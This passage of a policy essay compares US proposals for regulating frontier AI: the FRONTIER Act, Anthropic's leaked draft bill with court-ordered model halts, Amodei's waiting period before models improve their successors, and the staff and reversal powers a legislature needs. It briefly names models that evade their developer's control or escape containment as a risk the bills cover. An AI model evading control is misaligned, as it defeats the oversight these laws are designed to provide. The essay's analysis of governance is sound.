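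The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on the risks it covers, and the sponsors' summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. Safety advocates criticised this trade of state rules for federal ones before the bill took its final form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

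#### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would also use independent evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

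The bill differs most from the FRONTIER Act in what happens after the report. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judges would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that such an order would last 45 days.

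Speed matters because the model stays in use while the department prepares its petition and the court hears both sides. A judge can act within hours when the facts are clear, as American courts do with temporary restraining orders in other fields. But the danger of a frontier model is rarely clear, and a judge who has no technical staff and may not defer to anyone who does will need time.

Critics made several objections:

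- Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it.
- Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder than it is today for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop states from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk.
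- Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that the draft would set aside state laws without giving any federal agency the power to update the rules.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, attacked the draft from the other side. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would in time catch most of Silicon Valley. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and computing gets cheaper every year. The draft also has a $500 million revenue test, which would exempt most start-ups if it applies to all the main duties.

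Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in these rules. The government could order it to withdraw a model, and a court that owes the government no deference would protect it. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after being targeted by "a capricious executive branch." An honest official could want the same clause out of fear of arbitrary orders. But the FRONTIER Act addresses that fear with time limits, a hearing and a court review afterwards, while keeping the power to act quickly.

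Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's policy ideas could look like as a bill. The draft left out some policies Anthropic would like to see in law, he wrote, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the statement and objects that circulating a weak draft shows Congress what a company would settle for. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

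#### Amodei's waiting period

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan that differs from the draft in several ways. He proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

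The new device is a speed limit. A company that has trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve the next generation, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it is used to improve the next one.

This combines a delay with approval by silence, since the company can proceed without permission once the waiting period ends, unless the agency extends it. The drug reviews suggest that the agency will often decide in the last week. An FDA reviewer who is not finished can leave the drug off the market, but an agency that misses the end of Amodei's wait would lose its chance to prevent the use.

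The wait also depends on who decides whether a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could improve its model in many small steps and argue that none of them is significant. The agency must test every version if it makes the decision itself, but leaving the decision to the company lets the company determine when its own wait starts.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates the effect of the wait in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days that started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are midpoints of very wide ranges, and he calls the assumption about small improvements generous. On this estimate,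 the wait would cause a single delay of roughly its own length, which would not accumulate from one model to the next.

Lifland thinks the idea is promising but wants a longer wait. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and would pause that research as soon as possible to seek an agreement with China. He also expects bitter disputes over any decision to block a model, because the science of measuring the risks is immature. He would still give the government that power instead of trusting the companies to weigh the public's risk against their own gain.

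Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models as an experiment. In Lifland's model, the effect is about two weeks for the automation of AI research and four weeks for office work, if the company keeps up the wait throughout. A company that waits voluntarily falls behind its rivals, so it has good reason to want a law that binds them too. The same law would burden Anthropic less than a competitor that has not yet adopted evaluators or waits. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself.

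The plan doesn't fit that charge well on two points. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes weakening the companies' liability for harm, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal use through a defined administrative process, which is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to his own company's draft. But an offer in an essay isn't binding, and Congress will learn more about Anthropic's position from the next bill text that its lobbyists support.

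### What a legislature needs to use these devices

These procedures all set a deadline for debate, so they only work if someone can judge the matter before then. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical subjects, producing several hundred studies from the early 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Bundestag still has such an office, which reported on unmanned military systems in 2011, before the defence minister had asked for armed drones, and on autonomous weapons in 2020. Its reports did not settle the drone dispute, because most members who wanted more debate did not lack information. But members who do want an answer within seven days need advisers they can consult.

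The executive also needs staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for company safety frameworks, the rules for licensing evaluators and the criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. The evaluators would have to propose tests that nobody has yet agreed on. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose evaluations and audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". If the methods are late, the department will either miss the deadline or license evaluators who cannot yet do the job. A House committee took a small step in June by advancing a bill by Obernolte to put the government's existing AI standards centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal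 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Access to secrets is harder to arrange because companies and armed forces have good reasons to withhold details. The German government would not tell members which munition it had bought for the Heron TP, even in classified form. Yet in the Bundestag, a small body drawn from the budget committee approves the secret budgets of the intelligence services behind closed doors. It could do the same for the software in a weapon. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department and the attorney general the evaluators' full reports on request. Congress would receive each emergency order and a report every six months on how the secretary used the power. If those reports cover only the orders issued, members would not learn about warnings the secretary set aside.

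The last requirement is the power to reopen a decision. The German law of 2005 lets the Bundestag withdraw its approval of any mission, including one that it approved by silence. This makes approval by silence much safer, because the Bundestag can later reverse a mistake made in the first seven days. The American proposals are weaker on this point. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department review its thresholds every two years, but only to raise them. The department could therefore release companies from the rules but could not bring in smaller ones, even if cheaper methods made their models as dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the department could not set standards at all.

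Congress also has less freedom than the Bundestag to take back a power it has given to the executive. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a vote of one chamber is not enough and that Congress has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. With an expiry clause, the power ends without a new law, and the president needs Congress to restore it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 had such a clause, which would have ended its override of state laws after three years. The sponsors' summary of the bill they introduced in July gives no end date for the override.
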